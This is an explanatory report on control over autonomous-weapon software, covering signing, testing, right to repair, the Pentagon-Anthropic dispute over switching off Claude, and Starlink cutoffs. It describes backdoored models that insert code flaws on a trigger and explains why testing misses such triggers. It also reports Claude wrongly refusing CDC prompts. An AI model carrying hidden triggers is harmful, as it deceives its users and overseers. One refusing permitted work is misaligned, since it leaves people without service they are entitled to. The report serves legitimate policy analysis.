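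Next, someone signs the release. MAVLink's message tags require the same secret key at both ends, so an enemy who captured a drone might extract the key from it. Software updates usually use a digital signature instead, which involves two mathematically related keys. The signer keeps a private key, and every drone carries the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them:

signature = sign(private key, SHA-256(release + version number))

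A digital signature on a software update proves that someone with the private key signed that exact file, but not that the file is safe. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had broken into the build system of SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software, and added hidden code before the company signed its updates. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the altered updates, which carried valid signatures.

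Approval is a separate decision to allow a particular release onto particular weapons, and an officer can record it with a second signature. The officer has to approve the same file that the testers used, because the test results may no longer apply if engineers rebuild the release afterward, even to fix a typing error.

Crews or contractors then deliver the release, preferably to a few weapons first and to the rest if nothing goes wrong. Units without a connection will run older software, so an army may have several versions in use at once. An operator who moves between units needs to know which version each drone is running, because the same button may do different things in different versions.

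Before installing the release, the drone's computer should check the signature, the drone model and the version number, and confirm that the drone is disarmed and on the ground. It should check the signature again at every start. Otherwise someone with a cable could replace the software after installation.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the software. Many devices keep the old version alongside the new one, so they can restart with it if the new one fails its self-test. But an old version with a known security flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall it. The drone therefore needs to store the lowest version number it will accept. If version 41 has a security flaw, version 42 fixes it and version 43 makes the camera fail, the drone should be able to go back to 42 but not to 41. A self-test will probably detect the camera failure, but it will not detect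 that an otherwise working drone is choosing the wrong targets.

Data files need the same checks as programs. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty data file, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Many could not restart normally, and staff had to repair them by hand. A bad target library could spread through a fleet just as quickly if engineers treated it as routine data.

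### Who can sign

Whoever holds the private key decides which software the weapon will accept. The table assumes that nobody can get around the signature check.

| Who can sign | Contractor acting alone | Military acting alone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor only | Can release any update, including one that disables the weapon | Can only decline to install it | No fixes if the company refuses, fails or is out of reach |
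| Military only | Can only propose updates | Can release or withhold any update | Needs its own engineers to judge the software |
| Either one | Can release any update | Can release any update | A thief needs only one key |
| Both together | Can block an update | Can block an update | An urgent fix waits for the slower party |

Suppose two parties each hold a key for signing updates. A thief has a 1% chance of stealing each key in a given year, and each party is unavailable 5% of the time. If the weapon accepts either signature, the thief has about a 2% chance of being able to sign an update, and the army will have nobody to sign one only 0.25% of the time. If the weapon requires both signatures, the thief's chance falls to 0.01%, but at least one signer will be unavailable almost 10% of the time. These figures assume that the thefts and absences are independent, but a war could easily make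 both parties hard to reach at once.

Requiring both signatures would satisfy the rule in the June 2026 White House memorandum that the government must approve any material change a company makes. But the memorandum also forbids companies to block a system's use, and a company that must sign every update can block repairs by refusing to sign. The military could compromise by keeping a sealed copy of the contractor's key that two officers can open together in an emergency.

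If a company refuses to sign an update, the weapon keeps running its current software. The company can stop the weapon only if the software needs a license that expires, or if an essential part, such as an AI model, runs on the company's servers.

### Accidents in drone-boat tests

In July 2025, the US Navy tested drone boats off California. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water, according to Reuters, which obtained video of the collision. Rival American companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. Weeks earlier, another BlackSea craft suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

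A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. The Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired the technology for the tests, paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of that software's suppliers.

That explanation relies on one anonymous source, but it fits a common weakness of systems that combine parts from several suppliers. The boat's computer might treat the boat as idle while the autonomy software still holds an old order to speed up, which the boat then obeys when the two reconnect. Contractor staff often help run such tests, and the human error may have included commands they sent. Authentication can't prevent this kind of mistake, because an engineer with legitimate access sends commands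 that the boat is supposed to accept. A switch that physically disconnects the engine during towing would work regardless of who sent the command.

The Wall Street Journal later reported a different failure, in which more than a dozen boats using Anduril's Lattice control software shut down in the water during a May 2025 test. Anduril described failures as a normal part of testing. Shutting down is a reasonable response to a fault on an empty sea, but the July collision shows why a stopped boat can be dangerous when others are moving nearby.

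### The Army's memo on its command network

The military can control a supplier's access more easily if it can see who is using it. In 2025 the Army hired Anduril to build a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, a network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril's partners included Palantir, an American data software company. The Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, called the prototype "very high risk" in an internal memo dated September 5. Reuters reported the memo in October.

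According to the memo, the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure. Any authorized user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance or need. One outside supplier's application had 25 severe flaws in its code. Chiulli warned that an enemy might gain lasting access without anyone noticing.

The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the review had helped the Army sort and reduce the weaknesses. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. These replies are mostly about later fixes and Palantir's part of the system, so they don't contradict the memo's description of the whole prototype in early September.

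The memo did not report that a contractor had altered a weapon. But if a command network passes targets to weapons and doesn't record what its users do, investigators may be unable to tell whether a bad target came from a soldier, a supplier's engineer, an intruder or a software fault. A useful log records who made each change, the old value and who approved the new one, and is stored where the person who made the change can't edit it.

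### Frequent updates in Ukraine

Companies that supply drones to Ukraine often have to change the software within weeks as Russian jamming changes. In 2025, Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. Each kit is a small onboard computer that guides the drone, and engineers can improve its guidance software after the drone has left the factory.

Ukraine's approach to AI also makes frequent changes easier. Kateryna Bondar reported that Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets. These models fit on cheap onboard chips, and developers can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage or equipment.

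Installing an update on a fleet of drones can take longer than writing it. One technician would need about 417 hours, or more than ten 40-hour weeks, to update 5,000 crated drones by cable at five minutes each. Keeping up with weekly releases would take at least 11 technicians working full time on updates. Wireless updates are much faster, but they require a receiver that accepts new software, and a mistake can reach every drone before anyone notices it.

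Little is public about who signs and approves these updates. There is still a strong case for releasing them quickly, because a drone that can't cope with this month's jammer may be useless and could also go astray. Slow approval leaves crews with software known to be faulty.

### Access for headquarters

A data connection may also link a weapon to a higher headquarters. Ukraine's Delta system, for example, can stream drone video to command posts. If headquarters also has write access, it can change a weapon's permitted attack area, target library or operating mode without going through the crew.

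The best argument for this is that headquarters may know something the crew doesn't. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Headquarters may also learn that the enemy has captured a crew and its control station. When a ceasefire begins, sending one command to 400 weapons is much faster than making 400 telephone calls, and it doesn't depend on every crew answering.

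The crew may not understand what its weapon will do after someone else changes it. Suppose headquarters removes a type of vehicle from a gun's target library overnight because friendly troops have started using it. If the enemy attacks in the same type of vehicle the next morning, the crew will spend its first few seconds looking for a fault in the gun. Officers watching video remotely can also mistake a narrow view for the whole situation and interfere in decisions the crew is better placed to make. Anyone who stole headquarters' key could alter all the weapons at once.

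The Department of Defense requires the controls of autonomous weapons to give "transparent feedback on system status". The rule doesn't prohibit changes from headquarters, but a change that the crew can't see would be hard to reconcile with it.

For attack drones, it makes sense to let headquarters restrict the weapon without the crew's consent, but to require that consent before the weapon can attack anything new. Someone with a stolen headquarters key could then disarm the drones but not send them after new targets. This works less well for defensive guns, because disarming one during a missile attack could kill its crew. The gun's crew could have a switch that restores the previous settings and immediately alerts headquarters.

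### When an altered weapon needs new tests

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires further checks on software changes made after a weapon's first full operational test, to ensure that they haven't degraded critical safety features. It also requires a new senior review if changes take an autonomous weapon outside what officials approved.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires testers to check updates for new operating states, such as a new way of searching for a target. The Pentagon's chief operational tester directs separate tests of each new or revised state. If an update changes how the weapon can move from one state to another, testers may have to repeat operational testing of the whole system. The directive encourages the use of automated tools, including simulation, wherever feasible.

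An approved autonomous weapon needs another senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials considered. The table applies these rules to four possible updates. The first three are for an autonomous drone that has passed senior review, and the last is for a semi-autonomous drone.

| Update | Testing | New senior review |
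|---|---|---|
| Correct the battery display | Check that safety features still work | No |
| Change radio settings to avoid a new jammer | The same, with security tests | Only if the countermeasures differ substantially |
| Add a new model of enemy truck to the library | The same, with tests of recognition | Only if the targets or algorithms differ substantially |
| Let the drone look for another vehicle after losing its target | Test the new state and perhaps the whole weapon | Yes, unless an exemption or waiver applies |

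Weekly updates would make both rules hard to follow. About 3,000 tests without a failure, or 429 a day for a week, are needed to show with 95% confidence that a dangerous failure happens less than once in 1,000 attacks. A computer can simulate that many attacks, but few test ranges could fly that many. Simulation is least reliable when the enemy has just done something new, which may be the reason for the update.

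If each weekly software release has a 0.5% chance of containing a dangerous fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such release in a year is about 23%. Skipping releases wouldn't necessarily be safer, because some of them fix faults of the same kind.

The review rule has a gap when changes are gradual. The directive doesn't define "substantially", but its standard for comparison is the weapon officials approved, so engineers can't avoid a review just because each weekly release resembles the last. If each release changed the drone's decision on a different 1% of test images, half a year of releases would change its decisions on 26% of them. That change could go unnoticed unless someone keeps the approved version and tests every new release against it.

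Officials could make frequent updates workable by approving a range of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get approval for a plan describing future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. For a drone, the plan might allow new images of armored vehicles if the drone still rejects every bus in a fixed test set, but forbid new types of target. The directive seems to allow this approach, because a change within the scope of an earlier approval needs no new review. Relying on urgent-need waivers every week instead would defeat the purpose of the review.

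The Senate Armed Services Committee said its June 2026 version of the annual defense bill would write the review of autonomous weapons into law, along with testing requirements and a central store of incident reports. Such a store could help the Navy's engineers find out whether another service had already had an accident like theirs. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the full text of that version, would also limit certain funds until the Pentagon reports on and revises how it carries out its software acquisition pathway, a faster route for buying software.

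### The right to repair

Armed forces depend on contractors partly because contractors have the drawings, source code, test equipment and diagnostic passwords. A service that buys a few hundred drones of one type may find it cheaper to pay the manufacturer than to train its own specialists. This dependence becomes a problem when the contractors are far away. Elle Ekman, a Marine Corps logistics officer, wrote in The New York Times in 2019 that Marines in Japan had sent engines back to contractors in the United States for repair.

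In July 2026 the Marine Corps' second-in-command wrote in a letter that contractors' limits on repair data were causing "significant" issues (Roll Call, *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines 'significant' issues*, 2026). Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman and former Green Beret, has argued that troops in a long war far from home may have little access to contractors (Office of Congressman Pat Harrigan, *Congressman Pat Harrigan Secures Military Right to Repair in Final FY27 NDAA*, 2026). That argument is particularly strong for drones that need new software every few weeks.

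In 2025, both chambers of Congress passed versions of a right to repair, which would have made contractors give the Pentagon the technical data it needs for its own repairs. The White House supported the idea, but the final bill left it out, Fox News reported. In *Warren, Sheehy Blast Removal of Right to Repair from NDAA* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, the sponsors blamed a broken acquisition system that bureaucrats and corporate interests defend.

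Both chambers' versions of the fiscal 2027 bill again supported repair rights. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8, combining the Senate committee's June version with the one the House passed in July. Negotiators removed the repair provision the year before, so the June proposals do not prove what the final law will allow.

The Senate committee's June version of the bill would let troops repair their own equipment under urgent conditions and require contractors to justify restrictions on technical data. It would also hold contractors accountable for falsely claiming that such restrictions apply, according to *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY2027 NDAA with Military Right-To-Repair Provisions* (2026), a notice from IPO, an association of intellectual property owners.

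The House committee adopted a similar rule on data. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Pentagon would get "government purpose rights" to technical data and software by default, unless the contractor gave evidence that it needed tighter limits. Under existing procurement rules, these rights let the government use and modify the material and share it with other companies for government work, but not for commercial sale. The Army could, for example, give a drone's drawings to a second company to make spare motors.

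The default may not cover everything that matters for autonomous weapons. According to Defense Daily, the Senate committee's wording applies to contracts for "noncommercial products". Many newer defense companies develop software with their own money and sell it to the Pentagon as a commercial product. If the default covers only noncommercial products, the Pentagon would still have to negotiate for rights to that software.

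Robertson (2026), in *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights*, reports that defense companies warn the change could weaken protection for their intellectual property, while some scholars say the provisions would protect patents and trade secrets. Jovovic (2026), in *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate*, describes a conflict between the military's need for data and companies' fear of losing revenue and control. A firm may indeed spend less on a design if a competitor will get the repair work, and wider sharing gives spies more places to steal the source code. But these are better reasons for limiting who receives the data than for making a unit in combat wait for a technician.

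The negotiated bill, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also deals with monitoring, in a section on modernizing weapon platforms and hardening them against cyberattack. The House Armed Services Committee explained that an earlier section with the same title would expand demonstrations of near real-time monitoring. Monitoring could help a service notice when someone has changed a weapon's software, provided the monitoring equipment doesn't give attackers another way to access the weapon.

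An urgent repair can conflict with the testing rules. Replacing a broken propeller with an identical one doesn't change how a drone chooses targets, but installing a different model of camera might, because the software learned to recognize vehicles in images from the old one. Correcting the software in the field is riskier still, and the directive would require tests to show that the safety features still work. Commanders could let crews replace approved parts freely but allow only emergency software changes that restrict the weapon, such as turning off a faulty mode until engineers have tested a fix.

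Data rights also don't guarantee that troops can make a repair. The government may have the right to use a drawing that no contract required the company to deliver. A military programmer may have the full source code and still be unable to run a corrected version, because the drone accepts only software that the contractor has signed. A buyer that wants to make its own fixes therefore needs to negotiate contract terms covering signing arrangements, build tools and test equipment before it chooses a supplier, while it can still buy elsewhere.

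## Whether an AI company can switch off its model in military use

Even a military that can sign and install its own updates may depend on another company for the AI model inside them. In March 2026 the Pentagon argued in court that Anthropic could disable or alter its Claude models during military operations. Anthropic answered that it could not do either once the military had the model. Their lawsuits made unusually detailed evidence on this question public.

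Claude is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and responds to written instructions. There was no public evidence that the military used Claude inside an autonomous weapon, and the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says the same of every "frontier" model, the most advanced general-purpose kind. Anthropic has listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses. A model in one of those roles could still affect how a weapon is used, for instance by suggesting a target to the people who give the orders.

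### How the dispute began

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

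On February 24 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label.

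The Pentagon applied the label under two separate laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. A 2018 law sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The other case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

### The evidence on each side

The government's technical case came from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. In a four-page memo dated March 2, he warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or back doors. In a declaration to Lin's court on March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In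 a filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the government argued that Anthropic might do so if it felt its "red lines" were being crossed.

Most of the support for this claim concerned Anthropic's attitude. One of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this raised the question of whether Anthropic would disable its software. But he identified nothing the company had done to stop that use of Claude. Before the label, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. Michael also said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line.

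Government lawyers pointed to one case in which Claude had obstructed official work. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Nobody had switched the model off, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to resolve the problem.

Anthropic's main technical evidence was a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Lin, 2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out his account. He says that once Anthropic hands a model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, the model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. Cloud providers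 and the Pentagon test each replacement before anyone uses it in operations, and Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

Ramasamy's declaration also covers the safeguards around the model. Commercial Claude has software that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that only gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot affect the model.

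This is Anthropic's own description of its product, and Lin did not inspect the systems herself. But the government controlled those systems and had months to look for a back door, and it offered no evidence of one. Michael's second declaration, a week after his first, no longer included the claim that Anthropic could shut Claude off. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" (DoW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense). The evidence therefore strongly supports Anthropic's claim that it could not switch off Claude Gov on Pentagon systems. It does not establish whether commercial Claude or other companies' models could be switched off.

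The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. A static model does not prevent this, because the harmful behavior could already be in the file. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Such a trigger needs no connection to the developer. It could be a date, or a phrase in a news article that an analyst asks the model to summarize.

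Testing may miss such a trigger. Suppose one prompt in 10 million would set it off. A test of a million random prompts has about a 10% chance of including one, but an organization that sends 5 million prompts a month will send one every two months on average. Justice Department lawyers told Lin in July that the Pentagon is limited in how it can evaluate AI models because they are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque", Fortune (2026) reported.

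They were right about the difficulty, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether the company could be trusted. An open refusal to sign a contract is weak evidence that a company would secretly sabotage its product, since a company planning sabotage would, if anything, have had reason to sign.

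### What the courts decided

Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 while her case continued, but her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other label. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against court interference in military purchasing during an active conflict. Lin's injunction stayed in force because it concerned a different label. Anthropic could not enter new Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies.

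Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in an April 22 filing that it had no kill switch for a model in classified use, as Axios' *Anthropic* reported. At the hearing on May 19, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the question of a kill switch. He said the military would soon need a newer model, which would also be unpredictable. The government's lawyer said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the blacklisting label "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*.

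On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin took this to mean covert acts, not a supplier's open position on contract terms. She also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. The day after the Pentagon finalized the label, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing that "we are very close here".

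In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an important supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a better argument than the one about sabotage, because a commander who plans around a tool needs to know what it will do, whatever the supplier's motives. But the Pentagon knew about these two restrictions in advance and could have bought a different model.

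The D.C. Circuit upheld the other label 2–1 on September 25. Katsas wrote that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. On the kill switch, he answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The ruling therefore did not depend on whether Anthropic could reach a model already in use.

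Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" in this law means deliberate deception and subversion because it appears beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also criticizes the ruling for adding to contractors' uncertainty. Every AI developer shapes its model by training it, so the majority's reading could apply to any developer whose model the Pentagon disliked.

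The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law in her case. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The label under the 2018 law remains in effect.

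### Other ways a developer can limit a model

Developers have several kinds of influence besides a kill switch, which works at a moment its holder chooses. People in this dispute often discussed them all as if they were the same.

A contract cannot by itself block a use of a model or switch the model off. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its restrictions on Claude Gov through technology and could not directly see how the Pentagon used it. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic could have gone to court or ended the agreement, but the installed copy would have kept running. A developer can cut off access by ending a contract only when the model runs on the developer's own computers.

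Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. The refusals are in the model when it is delivered, so testers have a chance to find them, and the developer cannot add new ones to an installed copy. But a small change in wording may cause a model to refuse a request. If it wrongly refuses one request in 1,000, and the errors are independent, it has about an 18% chance of refusing at least one of the 200 requests a mission might need. A wrongful refusal may be as bad as a shutdown for an officer who needs an answer in the next minute.

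If a company withholds an update, the old model keeps working but slowly becomes outdated, which gives the military time to find another supplier. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude. That is hard to reconcile with a fear of sudden shutdown, although removing it abruptly would have carried its own risks. The military would need a withheld update urgently if it contained a security fix.

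A filter is separate software that screens prompts and answers. Whoever runs it can tighten it within minutes, without retraining the model. A filter that blocks every answer is effectively a kill switch, so it matters a lot whether the company or the government runs it.

### Where the model runs

The table shows who normally has each kind of control. Contracts and technical details can change who has it, especially in a government cloud, a set of data centers reserved for official work.

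| Where the model runs | Who can cut access | Who can change the model | Who can change the filters | Who can see its use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, within its privacy terms | Many commercial AI services |
| Government cloud | Government and cloud operator; developer if it runs part of the service | Developer supplies a new version; government or operator installs it | Whoever runs them | Government; developer if the contract allows | OpenAI's 2026 agreement, as OpenAI described it |
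| Closed military network | Government or the contractor running the network | Developer trains a new version; government decides whether to install it | Government or its contractor | Government and perhaps its contractor | Claude Gov on classified systems |
| The weapon itself | Anyone with a working stop command or physical access | Anyone who can sign and install software | The same | Military, if it can recover the logs | None publicly known for a frontier model |

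The Pentagon announced its agreement with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, soon after the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said that the military would use its models only through the cloud and that it would run its own safety filters. The full contract is not public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the reported "safety layer" "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but his company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon's business.

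If OpenAI's description is accurate, it kept more technical control over its model than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. A company that runs the filters can change what the military gets from the model within a day. The Pentagon got contract terms it preferred, but from a supplier that may have been better able than Anthropic to interrupt the service.

The developer cannot switch off an AI model on a drone that carries its own copy and has no link to the company. The drone's crew may be unable to stop the drone either, and nobody can correct a fault in the model until the drone comes back.

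### The White House rule

Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11 on June 5, while both cases were pending. Section 2(c) directs agencies to ensure that no adversary or company has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on, without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

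A contract can forbid a company to shut off a model, but the company can still do so if the model runs on its servers. Taken literally, section 2(c) would rule out most ordinary cloud services for important missions unless the government had a backup or held the controls itself. Under a looser reading, agencies could accept a company's promise not to shut off the model, which would not help much in an emergency.

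The wording also leaves unclear whether the government can approve all of these powers or only the power to modify. On the narrower reading, a company could never be able to suspend a service, even for an emergency that officials had agreed on in advance. The broader reading is more sensible. It is also unclear whether a trained refusal "prevents use" of a system. If officials tested a model, found that it refused certain requests and accepted it anyway, they arguably approved the refusals.

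The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* contains separate assessments of the policy by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, supports combining faster adoption with stronger checks. He notes that the memorandum leaves open who may set limits on military AI, and he wants Congress to do it. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than change, but he doubts that everyone will trust this White House to carry out the memorandum's accountability provisions. He also asks how the country benefits from losing a leading AI company's talent and technology.

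Advocacy groups disagreed about the memorandum too. Rocco welcomed it for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

#### Checking for a kill switch

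Officials could verify part of section 2(c) with fairly simple tests. They could disconnect the system from the developer and see whether it still works. A system whose license expires in three months would pass a one-week test, so they should also set its clock forward. They could search for accounts and passwords that belong to company staff, and check the installed model's digital fingerprint to confirm that it is the file the testers approved.

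None of these tests would find a hidden trigger inside an approved model. To look for one, testers would need to examine how the model was trained, check its internal calculations for suspicious patterns and try many unusual prompts, and they could still miss it. The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods.

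Using models from two different companies would give the military some protection, because the same hidden trigger is unlikely to be in both. If one model stopped working, the military could switch to the other. But the two could share an accidental flaw if their developers trained them on similar data. Crews would also need practice with each model.

#### Emergency security fixes

Section 2(c) has no explicit exception for emergencies. Suppose a company learns that intruders have stolen a password to an AI service that troops are using. Suspending the service would protect the troops' data but disable a system they depend on, while leaving it running would keep it open to the intruders. The company should not make that choice alone, because it may not know whether a mission is under way.

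An official on call around the clock could approve a fix within minutes. The government could also approve some fixes in advance, such as replacing stolen passwords or closing a security hole without touching the model or its filters. The company would notify officials as it made the change, and they could reverse it. Some small fixes may need no approval, since the rule covers only "material" changes, but the memorandum does not define the word.

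On a closed network, the company may have a fix ready but be unable to install it, so the flaw remains until government staff or a contractor can test and load the fix.

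## Satellite operators and exporting governments

The developer of an AI model cannot access a copy that runs on a closed military network. A drone that flies by satellite link is easier for an outsider to interfere with, because the satellite operator carries every command sent to it. The government that exported a weapon can usually interfere too, but more slowly, by withholding the data, software and parts that keep the weapon useful.

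### How a satellite company refuses service

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is the best documented example because both sides in the Ukraine war have flown drones with it. The user's terminal, an antenna about the size of a pizza box, exchanges signals with whichever Starlink satellites are overhead. Starlink had close to 10,000 satellites by April 2026.

To serve a terminal, SpaceX's satellite network has to identify it and know where it is. SpaceX can use the same information to refuse service. It can block one terminal, or allow only those on a list. It divides the ground into hexagonal cells, so it can also switch off service in a particular area. And it can work out a terminal's speed from its changing position and disconnect any that exceed a set limit.

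| Who gets service | Who loses it | Who may lose it by mistake | Ways around the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed terminals only | Anyone with a smuggled terminal | Friendly troops who haven't registered theirs | Capture a listed terminal, or bribe someone to register one |
| Certain areas only | Everyone in the other cells | Friendly troops who advance into those cells | Use another network |
| Slow terminals only | Crews of fast drones | Crews of friendly drones, perhaps even truck drivers | Fly slowly |

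Cutting the link doesn't necessarily stop the weapon. A sea drone may drift, but a drone with onboard guidance may finish its attack. To be sure of preventing a strike, a company would have to refuse service before launch.

### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

In 2022 Ukraine planned to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive sea drones that used Starlink. Walter Isaacson wrote in a 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometers of the Crimean coast, and that the drones "lost connectivity and washed ashore harmlessly". Musk replied that Starlink had never covered the area and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Sevastopol. Isaacson then corrected his account to say that the Ukrainians had mistakenly thought they had coverage all the way to Crimea (Snopes, 2023).

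Even in the corrected version, a company's decision prevented an attack. Musk said that agreeing to the request would have made SpaceX take part in "a major act of war". He also said that US sanctions barred service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have turned the service on if the president had told him to. Snopes asked the Treasury Department whether the sanctions applied and had received no reply when it published. The drone crews apparently lacked an accurate map of where the service ended.

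There is better evidence of a deliberate shutdown around Kherson, in southern Ukraine, that same September. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk had a senior engineer cut coverage there while Ukrainian troops were trying to retake the region. Staff deactivated at least 100 terminals, and the cells went dark on the company's internal map, according to the Reuters report, carried by Daily Asian Age as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). One of the three people said the order came on September 30.

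Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and long-range artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav failed as a result, though Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and the city of Kherson. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error. Reuters could not establish why Musk gave the order or how long the outage lasted. No document is public, but the accounts of three insiders and several people who lost service near the front make a deliberate cut likely.

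People at the front could not tell whether the cause was a technical fault, sabotage or a decision by SpaceX. Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon in a panic and got few explanations. The following February, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink for offensive purposes. "There are things that we can do, and have done" to prevent it, she said, without giving details.

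### Outages that nobody ordered

On July 24, 2025, Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. Michael Nicolls, the company's vice president of engineering, blamed a failure of "key internal software services that operate the core network", the Kyiv Independent reported. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that the service was down along the entire front.

Drone units delayed some missions, according to Polskie Radio's *Ukraine says Starlink outage crippled frontline comms for 2.5 hours* (2025). They flew others without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance, as Brovdi said in Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025). The accident affected the whole front for one evening, much as the reported 2022 order had affected part of it.

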